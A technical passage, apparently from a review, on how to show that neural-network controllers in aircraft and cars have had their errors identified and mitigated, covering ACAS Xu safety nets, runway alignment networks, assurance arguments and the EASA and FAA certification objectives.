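A different method replaces sampling confidence with limits on how fast the two controllers can change. In *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026) derive this bound for a state at distance r from a training point:

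error ≤ (L_MPC + L_NN) · r + ε

Here ε is the largest error at the training points, and each L is the most that the controller's action can change per unit of distance. If ε is 0.01, the two rates add up to 5, and the tolerance is 0.1, then every state must lie within 0.018 of a training point. If r is the largest difference in any single input, covering inputs between 0 and 1 takes 28 values per input. Two inputs would need 784 training points and four would need about 615,000, so the number of points grows with the number of inputs in the same way as it does for a sweep.

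The bound also requires the nearby training point to lie in the same region of smooth MPC behaviour. Alsmeier and colleagues point out that spacing training points closely does not ensure this, because the regions can have any shape. If developers only estimate the rates of change, the guarantee depends on the accuracy of those estimates.

### When only labelled images are available

A camera-based controller can receive far too many different images for a sweep to cover, even if its developers shrink them first. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that helps keep an aircraft on the centre line after touchdown. The network estimates the aircraft's heading and its sideways distance from the line. Its developers cropped and shrank each image to 8 by 16 pixels.

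Even if a computer could process every possible image, nobody would have the right answers to check all the outputs against. The label for an image is the aircraft's true position and heading, which the developers know only because a flight simulator produced the image. They have 179,327 labelled images for training and 26,396 for testing, all from one simulated runway and a camera on the right wing.

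The table gives the average squared error on the test images, adding the errors in distance and heading together.

| Test images | Network trained on this condition only | Network trained on all four |
|---|---|---|
| Morning | 2.32 | 3.23 |
| Afternoon | 3.27 | 3.73 |
| Overcast | 1.17 | 2.73 |
| Night | 21.59 | 15.74 |

The network trained on all four conditions does four to six times worse at night than in the other conditions. If distances are in metres and the whole night-time figure came from the distance estimate, the typical error would be about 4 metres. But the averages show only that night is difficult, not which night images would send the aircraft off the runway.

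### Searching for images that cause failures

Developers can find such images by searching over the aircraft's states instead of all possible images. A simulator produces the image for each state. With 100 sideways positions, 60 headings and 1,000 positions along the runway, there would be 6 million images for each lighting condition, which would take about 17 hours at 100 images a second.

The program runs the network on each image, calculates the steering command and works out where the aircraft will be a moment later. It links these steps to find every starting state from which the aircraft leaves the runway. Developers then group the images along those paths by shared features, such as a particular marking or a shadow.

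Suppose the aircraft is 8 metres right of the centre line, and the network mistakes another marking for the line. The network estimates that the aircraft is 2 metres to the left, so the controller steers further right. If the network is correct again at 9 metres, the aircraft returns to the centre and the mistake does no harm. If the mistake continues all the way to the edge, the aircraft leaves the runway, and the search keeps only errors of this second kind.

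A search that uses a simulator can be complete only for the simulated states and conditions. If the simulator never renders tyre marks or standing water, the search can't find failures they cause.

### Turning failures into a runtime detector

A camera almost never produces exactly the same image twice, so a safety net cannot look up an image as it would an exact grid point. Developers therefore train a second network on the images from the search, labelled by whether they led to a failure. When this detector flags an image in operation, the controller switches to a fallback, such as braking to a stop or handing over to the pilot.

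The detector's detection rate is the share of failing images that it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless images that it flags. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images lead to failure, the detection rate is 95% and the false-alarm rate is 2%. The detector flags 95 failing images and misses 5. It also flags 198 harmless ones, so about two thirds of its alarms are false. Lowering the alarm threshold would catch more failures but also trigger the fallback more often. Because the detector generalises, it may flag failing images that the search never produced, but it can also miss ones similar to those it was trained on.

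A detector can also work without examples of failures. *Runway Sign Classifier*, by Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, uses two networks that each look for airport signs in camera images. The system could be used to brake an aircraft automatically before it crosses a holding position without permission. Different people built the networks in different programming languages and trained them on images from different flight simulators, to make shared mistakes less likely.

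A monitor blocks the output if the networks name different signs or if the area shared by their boxes around the sign is less than 0.32 of the total area the boxes cover. This threshold is loose, since two equal boxes still pass when one is shifted sideways by half its width, which gives a ratio of one third.

Dmitriev and colleagues chose 0.32 so that the system would give an output more than 95% of the time. They also report an average precision of 100% for one of the networks on simulated test images. Neither figure measures the share of wrong outputs that the monitor stops. To measure that, developers would have to count the images the first network got wrong and how many of those the monitor blocked. The overlap statistics also contain a mistake. The reported standard deviation is 0.54, but a quantity between 0 and 1 with the reported mean of 0.66 can't have a standard deviation above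 0.47.

The image requirements cover three airports, four kinds of weather, four times of day, and three ranges each for distance, camera height and sideways offset. That makes 1,296 combinations. Developers can check that they have images for every combination, but each combination contains an enormous number of possible images. Night is not among the four times of day, although it was the hardest condition for the runway alignment network.

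### The runway alignment system

The US Federal Aviation Administration published Paul and colleagues' work in July 2026, though not as official policy. The system is hypothetical, and for research purposes Paul and colleagues assign it design assurance level A, the level for functions whose failure could be catastrophic.

Paul and colleagues identify errors by starting with what could go wrong for the aircraft and working down to the network. The aircraft could lose its steering or steer incorrectly. Either could happen if the camera units provide no correction data or misleading data. At the lowest level, the network may give a wrong output for a slightly distorted image, or the input may differ too much from the training data.

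| | Sweep of HCAS and VCAS | Runway alignment assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Each entry | one input and its correct advisory | a type of failure |
| Number of entries | about 7,500 and 814,000 | 6 |
| Complete? | yes, for the declared grid | no |
| Mitigation | the stored advisory | training data, input filter, three cameras and an alarm |

They state that their list is not exhaustive and that it is hard to prove that anyone has found every failure condition of a real-world system. They also expect the network to be wrong on some ordinary images it has never seen. Nothing inside the network can reveal such an error, so they rely on other parts of the aircraft to catch it.

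The assessment sets no limit on the size of an error. The requirements include computing the heading angle but set no accuracy for it, and they omit the sideways distance. Without a tolerance, developers can't decide which outputs count as errors, even on labelled images.

The input filter rejects images that are too different from the training data. This prevents some wrong outputs but also leaves the aircraft without correction data. The assessment classifies this loss as catastrophic if it happens in all three camera units, and fog could affect all three at once. Paul and colleagues leave open how to define an abnormal image for the filter.

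The flight management system must also announce a failure when all three units disagree for 10 consecutive cycles. This rule would miss an error that two or three units share, which is a serious gap if all three use networks trained on the same data. Developers would also have to decide how large a difference counts as disagreement. At one image a second, the rate used to collect the training data, an aircraft rolling at 30 m/s would travel 300 metres during those 10 cycles, compared with 15 metres at 20 cycles a second. Paul and colleagues describe the three-camera design as a simple illustration, so a finished system might not have these gaps.

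### Known and unknown hazardous scenarios

Road-vehicle engineers have a standard for hazards that arise when nothing is broken. ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers cases such as a working camera system that fails to recognise a pedestrian in low sun. It divides scenarios into four groups:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | confirm that the vehicle handles them | change the design or restrict its use |
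| Unknown | no action needed | search for them and show that the remaining risk is acceptable |

A test that reveals an unknown hazardous scenario makes it known, so developers can deal with it. A sweep of a finite grid finds every disagreement on that grid, but a car in traffic has no finite list of scenarios to test.

In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) show one way to use newly found failures. Their example is a self-parking car that has to detect pedestrians. They start from a hazard, such as a pedestrian hidden behind an object, and trace it back to measurable conditions such as rain, fog, lighting and speed. A decision tree then learns from simulated drives which combinations of these conditions are within the safe operating limits.

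The published rules show why developers need to check such limits. One excludes all speeds above 43.79 km/h under certain conditions, while another allows speeds above 56.64 km/h under the same conditions in light rain. The two contradict each other unless an upper limit is missing from the first. If the fog value is the visibility in metres, as the list of conditions suggests, another rule allows fast driving in heavy rain when visibility is poor but excludes it when visibility is better. A tree trained on a limited set of drives can learn patterns like this by chance.

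Developers can make a statistical claim about the failures they have not found. If the network had been within tolerance on all 26,396 runway test images, the usual bound from failure-free tests would put its error rate below about one image in 8,800. With 30 images per landing, that could still mean an error in one landing in 290. This figure does not apply to real landings, because the images all came from a single simulated runway.

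Developers can also estimate the chance that the next test will reveal a new type of failure. If k types have each appeared exactly once in n independent tests, the Good–Turing estimate of that chance is roughly k/n. For example, four such types in 10,000 tests give a chance of about 0.04%. The estimate does not show what the undiscovered failures look like or how much harm they could do, and it no longer applies if the car moves to a city with different traffic.

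Some measures, such as limiting speed, reduce the harm from failures that nobody has found. If the parking car fails to detect a pedestrian, an impact at 5 km/h has one thirty-sixth of the energy of an impact at 30 km/h, whatever caused the failure.

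## What evidence must an assurance argument give for identification?

To convince an aviation authority that a list of errors is complete, developers must present an assurance argument, which breaks the claim into smaller ones until a test result, a proof or a review directly supports each of them. Damour and colleagues wrote one for the ACAS Xu networks and their safety net. Their argument has 120 elements and covers the development of the whole subsystem, and their paper describes a few parts in detail.

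In Damour and colleagues' notation, a *claim* is what the developers want to establish, and *evidence* is a document that supports it, such as a test report. *Reasoning* explains why the evidence is enough, and *backing* gives grounds for trusting that reasoning. A *defeater* describes circumstances in which the claim could be false. The scheme goes back to the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's work on how people argue. Damour and colleagues adapted their version from RESSAC, a European industry project that contributed to a US initiative on alternative ways to certify aircraft systems.

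### Identify, then mitigate

To argue that the ACAS Xu network is robust, Damour and colleagues built on an earlier argument pattern for machine learning subsystems. One of its main premises is that developers should identify and mitigate the real-world situations to which the subsystem is not robust.

1. The table's decisions define correct behaviour, because authorities have already recognised the standard that contains the table.
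2. The network is correct in a box if it gives only advisories that the table has at the box's corners.
3. Verification tools check every box, and the developers record each box that does not pass. These are the identified situations.
4. The safety net supplies the table's answers in the recorded boxes. This is the mitigation.
5. The network therefore decides only where it behaves like the table.

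The argument replaces "real-world situations" with boxes of input values, which is valid only if the inputs correctly describe what is happening around the aircraft. For example, a faulty sensor might report that an intruder on the left is on the right. The network and the table agree on the reported input, so its box is not on the list, but the controller may turn the aircraft towards the intruder. The safety assessment of the whole aircraft has to cover such faults, because comparing the network with the table cannot reveal them.

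Damour and colleagues include the defeater that using the standardised table may not be enough to show that the system conforms, because nobody can trace a network's decisions back to written requirements. They respond with simulations that compare the combined controller with the real table. These simulations also test the list of errors, because the two controllers should give the same advisories throughout if they start from the same state and receive the same measurements. Any difference means that the search missed an error or that the lenient rule for mixed boxes allowed the network to differ.

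Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues (2022) developed the argument further in *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques*, organising it around the objectives of an industry standard that was still being drafted. As Christensen and colleagues summarise it, the table is the formal specification, so exact agreement between the combined controller and the table amounts to exhaustive verification against the requirements. Gabreau and colleagues warn that their argument is a free interpretation of the unpublished draft and may have to change in parts.

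### How AMLAS treats erroneous behaviour

AMLAS, a general method that the University of York published in 2021, does not require a complete list of the inputs where a model is wrong. Its six stages cover scope, safety requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment, and each produces evidence and part of a safety argument. In the deployment stage, developers log the model's known erroneous behaviour and design the surrounding system to tolerate it.

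Since the log may be incomplete, developers must also show that the system can cope with unlogged errors. Suppose a car's network misses a pedestrian in 5% of images. If the misses were independent, the network would miss the same pedestrian in five consecutive images about three times in ten million. But if it misses a pedestrian in deep shadow, it will probably miss them again in the next image, so developers also need evidence about how long misses last.

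For HCAS, the log could contain all of the roughly 7,500 errors on the grid with their correct advisories, and would then be the same as the safety net. Damour and colleagues' argument relies on such a list and has no second defence against a missed error, so it needs stronger evidence that the list is complete than an AMLAS argument does. A gap in the list matters less if the developers can also show that an occasional wrong advisory does not lead to a collision.

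### Eight sub-claims and their defeaters

The claim "we have identified every error, and none of them reaches the aircraft" depends on eight smaller claims. The table lists possible evidence and one defeater for each.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The reference is valid | the authority's acceptance of the table, a comparison of the developers' copy with the original, and simulations of the table in flight | the table marks encounters as clear and then alerts again |
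| The domain is complete | a comparison of the declared ranges with the aircraft's limits, and a range check in flight | the aircraft flies at 400 ft/s, but the search assumed 200 ft/s |
| The comparison rule is right | a written rule for ties, excluded advisories and values between grid points, with a review by the table's designers | the original system interpolates scores, but the search used the nearest point |
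| The search misses nothing | a recorded result for every point or box, and a total that matches the declared domain | the program counts a timeout as a pass |
| The tool is trustworthy | results from an independent program, tests with planted errors, or tool qualification | both programs use the same faulty code to read the table |
| Every flagged input reaches the fallback | a test that looks up every stored entry through the check module | the software stores an angle in one number format and searches for it in another |
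| The deployed code is the code that the developers checked | a sweep with the final program on the flight computer | the compiler reorders a sum, which changes an advisory |
| Every relevant change leads to a new search | a record that ties the list to exact versions of the network, table, grid and compiler | someone retrains one network and keeps the old list |

For each defeater, developers must either show that it does not apply or change the design or the claim. They can deal with the unexpected speed of 400 ft/s with a range check that hands control to another system. The repeated alerts are a real fault of the ACAS Xu table, so developers can't show that this defeater does not apply. They can claim only that the controller matches the table, and must argue separately that the table is safe enough.

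Small doubts about the sub-claims add up. If the developers are 99% sure of each one, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 8%. To keep that chance below 1%, the average doubt about a sub-claim has to be below one in 800. Strong evidence for the search therefore can't compensate for weak evidence elsewhere. These figures are not accident rates, because a false sub-claim may leave only a few harmless errors uncorrected.

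For a finite grid, software can check much of the argument by confirming that the sweep visited every point, that the check module finds every entry, and that the flight computer gives the expected advisories. The sweep can't show that the table is valid, that the declared ranges suit the aircraft, or that the comparison rule matches the original system, because it assumes all three. Reviewers should therefore focus on these assumptions, especially since a sweep with the wrong comparison rule can finish without any sign of a problem.

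To ensure that changes trigger a new search, developers can calculate a digital fingerprint of each network file, the table, the grid definition and the compiler settings. The build script then does not build flight software if any fingerprint differs from the one recorded during the last search. European guidance has a related rule, according to *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer. If developers change the development environment or the platform that runs the network, the earlier certification does not carry over automatically, and they must analyse which assurance objectives to reassess.

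### Can the search program be trusted?

A mistake in the search program can harm the aircraft by writing a wrong advisory into the safety net or by clearing a point where the network is wrong. Aviation software standards deal with such risks through *tool qualification*, in which developers show that a tool is reliable enough for its intended use.

Whether a tool needs qualification depends on whether anyone checks its output. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) wrote in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities that an AI-based tool may not need qualification if someone verifies its output fully and independently. If nobody does, and safety depends on the output, developers should qualify the tool, with stricter requirements where the risk is higher. The same reasoning applies to conventional tools, including a sweep program, which contains no AI.

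Other programmers can fully verify a sweep with little effort by writing a second program that reads the original table, runs the combined controller on every grid point and reports any disagreement. If it finds none, the developers don't have to trust the program that built the safety net, because any wrong or missing entry would have caused a disagreement. They still have to trust the second program, so it should not share code with the first.

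Developers can test whether the second program detects errors by changing the controller's advisory at 1,000 random grid points and running the check again. If it finds all 1,000 planted errors, the usual statistical bound gives 95% confidence that it misses no more than 0.3% of such errors. For the 814,000 errors of the VCAS networks, that could still mean missing about 2,400. This test can therefore reveal a broken check, but it can't replace a complete independent check.

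A verifier's report that a box contains no errors is harder to confirm than a counterexample, which can be checked by running the network once. In Damour and colleagues' procedure, the slower exact solvers examined only the boxes that DeepPoly had left undecided. If a bug led DeepPoly to accept a box that contained errors, no other tool would examine that box. Developers could run a second verifier, built by another team, on all the accepted boxes and test random inputs inside them. Any disagreement would expose a bug, but finding none would be only weak evidence that the results are correct.

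The training software needs less trust because a sweep checks the finished network. A bug in the training software can only make the safety net larger. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA's objective LM-03 requires developers to identify their training environment, and to qualify it if they want to rely on it as evidence. EASA prefers them to rely on it as little as possible, which a sweep makes easy.

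### What EASA's objectives ask for

EASA calls its approach to trained models *learning assurance*. Bezzecchi and colleagues quote its definition, which requires evidence that developers have found and corrected errors "in a data-driven learning process". These errors, such as wrong labels or unsuitable training data, differ from the wrong outputs in a safety net, because a network can disagree with the table even if its training process was faultless. The definition also requires the trained component to meet its requirements, generalise and be robust.

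Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper, published in 2024, turns this into numbered objectives. Those beginning with LM concern the trained model, and IMP objectives concern the version that runs on the aircraft. Christensen and colleagues argue that their sweep addresses eleven of the objectives, and this table covers the five most relevant here. The third column gives their interpretation, which EASA has not necessarily accepted.

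| Objective | What EASA asks for | Christensen and colleagues' answer | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM-04 | measurable bounds on generalisation | no remaining error at any grid point | inputs between grid points |
| LM-10 | verification of the trained model against its requirements | a comparison with the table at every grid point | the network alone fails at thousands of points |
| LM-12 | stability of the trained model across its whole domain | the sweep includes every edge case on the grid | a tiny change in the input can change the advisory |
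| LM-13 | robustness in adverse conditions | the same sweep, plus a range check | a faulty sensor can give a wrong value within the range |
| IMP-11 | verification of the deployed model against its requirements | exactly one network or table covers each input | the published sweep did not run on flight hardware |

*Generalisation* means performing as well on new inputs as on the training data. Statistical theory can bound the gap between the two error rates. One simple bound, for n randomly chosen training examples, is

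gap ≤ √((ln H + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

H is the number of different networks that the parameters could represent, and 1 − δ is the confidence. Each HCAS network has 21,105 parameters of 32 bits each, so H is at most 2^675,360. Even if the 53,792 grid points were a random sample from a larger set, the bound at 95% confidence would be 2.09, or 209 percentage points, which is useless because no gap can exceed 100. A VCAS network has 41,809 parameters but far more training data, so its bound is 34 points, which is still far too loose for a safety claim.

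The sweep avoids this problem because the training data include every grid point. The gap on the grid is therefore zero, but it would also be zero for a network that was wrong at 20% of the points. The safety net reduces the errors to zero. Christensen and colleagues combine these two results when they say that storing every deviation makes the generalisation gap zero. An assurance argument needs to state the network's exact error rate separately from the combined controller's having no disagreements on the grid.

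The same distinction affects LM-10. If the trained network must agree with the table everywhere, it fails its requirement, and the safety net corrects the failures afterwards. Damour and colleagues avoid this problem by giving each part its own requirement. The network must behave like the table outside the listed boxes, the safety net must reproduce the table inside them, and the switching logic must choose correctly between the network and the safety net.

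For IMP-11, the developers need results from the program that will run on the aircraft. The published safety nets store their networks as files for PyTorch, which is software for training and running networks on ordinary computers. Converting these files for a flight computer could change some advisories through rounding. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a separate objective, LM-06, which requires developers to document any such conversion and show that it does not degrade the model's behaviour. Repeating the sweep with the converted program would provide this evidence for every grid point.

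The sweep goes well beyond what EASA expects for objective LM-16, which concerns the completeness of verification. EASA suggests meeting it partly by covering all pairs of parameters. An HCAS network has three inputs, and 41 × 41 = 1,681 carefully chosen points could include every pair of values while leaving 97% of the grid untested. An error that occurs only for one particular combination of distance, bearing and heading could easily be among the untested points, but the sweep would find it.

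Some objectives need evidence beyond a list of errors. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA expects developers to validate performance on independent data, while the HCAS and VCAS developers used the whole grid for both training and testing. The developers' reason is sound for a finite grid, but the authority would have to accept their approach as an alternative to independent data. EASA also requires explanations suited to pilots and engineers, and recorded data for monitoring and accident investigation. A list of errors provides neither, though the controller could record whether each advisory came from the network or the safety net.

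### The mapping to Proposed Issue 03

EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper in June 2026, with new numbers for the objectives. Christensen and colleagues say that their main arguments carry over without becoming weaker:

| Issue 02 | Proposed Issue 03 |
|---|---|
| LM-04 | S-LM-06 and SU-LM-14 |
| LM-10 | SU-LM-11 |
| LM-12 | SU-LM-12 |
| LM-13 | SU-LM-13 |
| IMP-11 | SU-IMP-06 and SU-IMP-07 |

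LM-10 has kept almost the same wording. The important change is that EASA has split LM-04 into S-LM-06, which concerns bounds that developers derive in advance, and SU-LM-14, which concerns checking generalisation afterwards. Christensen and colleagues argue that the sweep satisfies SU-LM-14, but acknowledge that statistical bounds are still too loose to satisfy S-LM-06 for large networks. The calculation for HCAS and VCAS suggests that the bounds are too loose for small networks too. Under Issue 02, the sweep could be offered as a replacement for such bounds, but with separate objectives, developers would have to persuade EASA that an exact result afterwards makes a bound in advance unnecessary. Christensen and colleagues leave a full mapping until EASA has finalised the document.

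### Does zero error on the grid show robustness between grid points?

The evidence needed depends on whether the software rounds its inputs. EASA wants evidence of stability across the whole operational design domain, which for HCAS includes every distance from 0 to 56,000 ft. The sweep checks only 32 of those distances, so if the network received unrounded measurements, developers would also need a method such as the box check to meet LM-12 and LM-13.

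Christensen and colleagues first round every state to a grid point, so their sweep can support a claim about the whole domain, provided that the rounding is part of the system under assessment and has its own evidence. They state that the guarantee applies only to the discretised domain, and they leave an extension to continuous intervals for future work.

Even with rounding, a small change in the input can change the advisory. In the one-dimensional example, a range of 42.4 rounds to 40 and gives "turn", while 42.6 rounds to 45 and gives "clear". The table does the same. Any controller that chooses between separate advisories has to switch somewhere, so a requirement that small changes never affect the output would be impossible to meet. Developers can instead require that the advisory changes only where the reference's advisory changes, which the sweep can confirm.

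They can also use its results to see how common such boundaries are. Each point in an HCAS network's grid, except those at the edges, has six nearest neighbours, one on either side in distance, bearing and heading. Comparing each point's advisory with those of its neighbours would map the states where a small measurement error could change the advisory.

Agreement on the grid is only part of the evidence for robustness under the "adverse conditions" in LM-13. Christensen and colleagues argue that the sweep covers all edge cases inside the domain and that a range check detects everything outside it. But if noise moves the measured range between 42.4 and 42.6 every second, the advisory could alternate between "turn" and "clear", even though each advisory agrees with the table and passes the sweep. Developers need simulations with realistic noise and sensor faults to find out whether this sequence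 is dangerous.

### Where the rules stand

Developers can't yet show compliance with a finished standard for machine learning in aircraft. EUROCAE and SAE International, which write aviation standards, set up a joint committee in 2019. Its main document is ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. EUROCAE invited comments on a draft in August 2025. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation from the same month, gave June 2026 as the publication target. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page listed ED-324 as a draft, with a new target of 31 December. Supporting information and guidance on use cases are due in June 2027.

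EASA's rules are also unfinished. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that EASA had not yet published its responses to public comments. A second proposal will apply the specifications to particular areas of aviation. EASA (2026) accepted comments on Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper until 12 August. Until the rules are final, the agency handles early applications through special conditions for individual projects, based on the concept papers.

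Issue 02 covers systems that assist people or work with them. This fits Christensen and colleagues' assumption that a pilot judges whether an advisory is safe before following it. But ACAS Xu can also turn an unmanned aircraft automatically. If nobody supervises the turn in real time, it would probably count as advanced automation, which only the proposed Issue 03 covers.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has started with individual applications. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, describe an approved means of compliance for a Collins system that recommends cruising altitudes. Like the ACAS Xu networks, its small neural network replaces a much larger computation. The original algorithm could therefore serve as a reference, although they do not report a complete search for inputs where the network disagrees with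 it. The system is at design assurance level D, which is for functions whose failure has only minor effects, and the pilot decides whether to follow its advice.

The FAA is concerned that ED-324 concentrates on the development process at the expense of the deployed product. It expects developers to measure six characteristics of a trained model: precision, behaviour inside and outside the intended domain, expected error, confidence, sensitivity to input changes, and completeness of the data. A sweep of the final program fits this approach well because it gives exact values for precision and expected error on the grid, and its data cover every grid point. Developers would still need evidence about sensitivity and about inputs outside the domain.

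However, aircraft collision avoidance may be too critical for the first approvals. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will initially accept machine learning only below levels A and B, and that the first edition of ED-324 will cover only levels C and D. According to Christensen and colleagues, an incorrect collision avoidance advisory could be catastrophic, which would normally put the function at level A. The most complete identification argument would then be for a system outside both limits.

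The safety net does not justify a lower assurance level for the network, because it holds answers only for known errors and nothing checks the network's advisory at the other 97.77% of VCAS grid points. EASA does not allow a lower level merely because the network is one part of a larger system, and the FAA gave Collins no such reduction either. If the aircraft needs only advisories, not scores, the binary decision diagrams that Boniol and colleagues built may be easier to certify. They contain no machine learning, so developers could seek approval under existing software standards.
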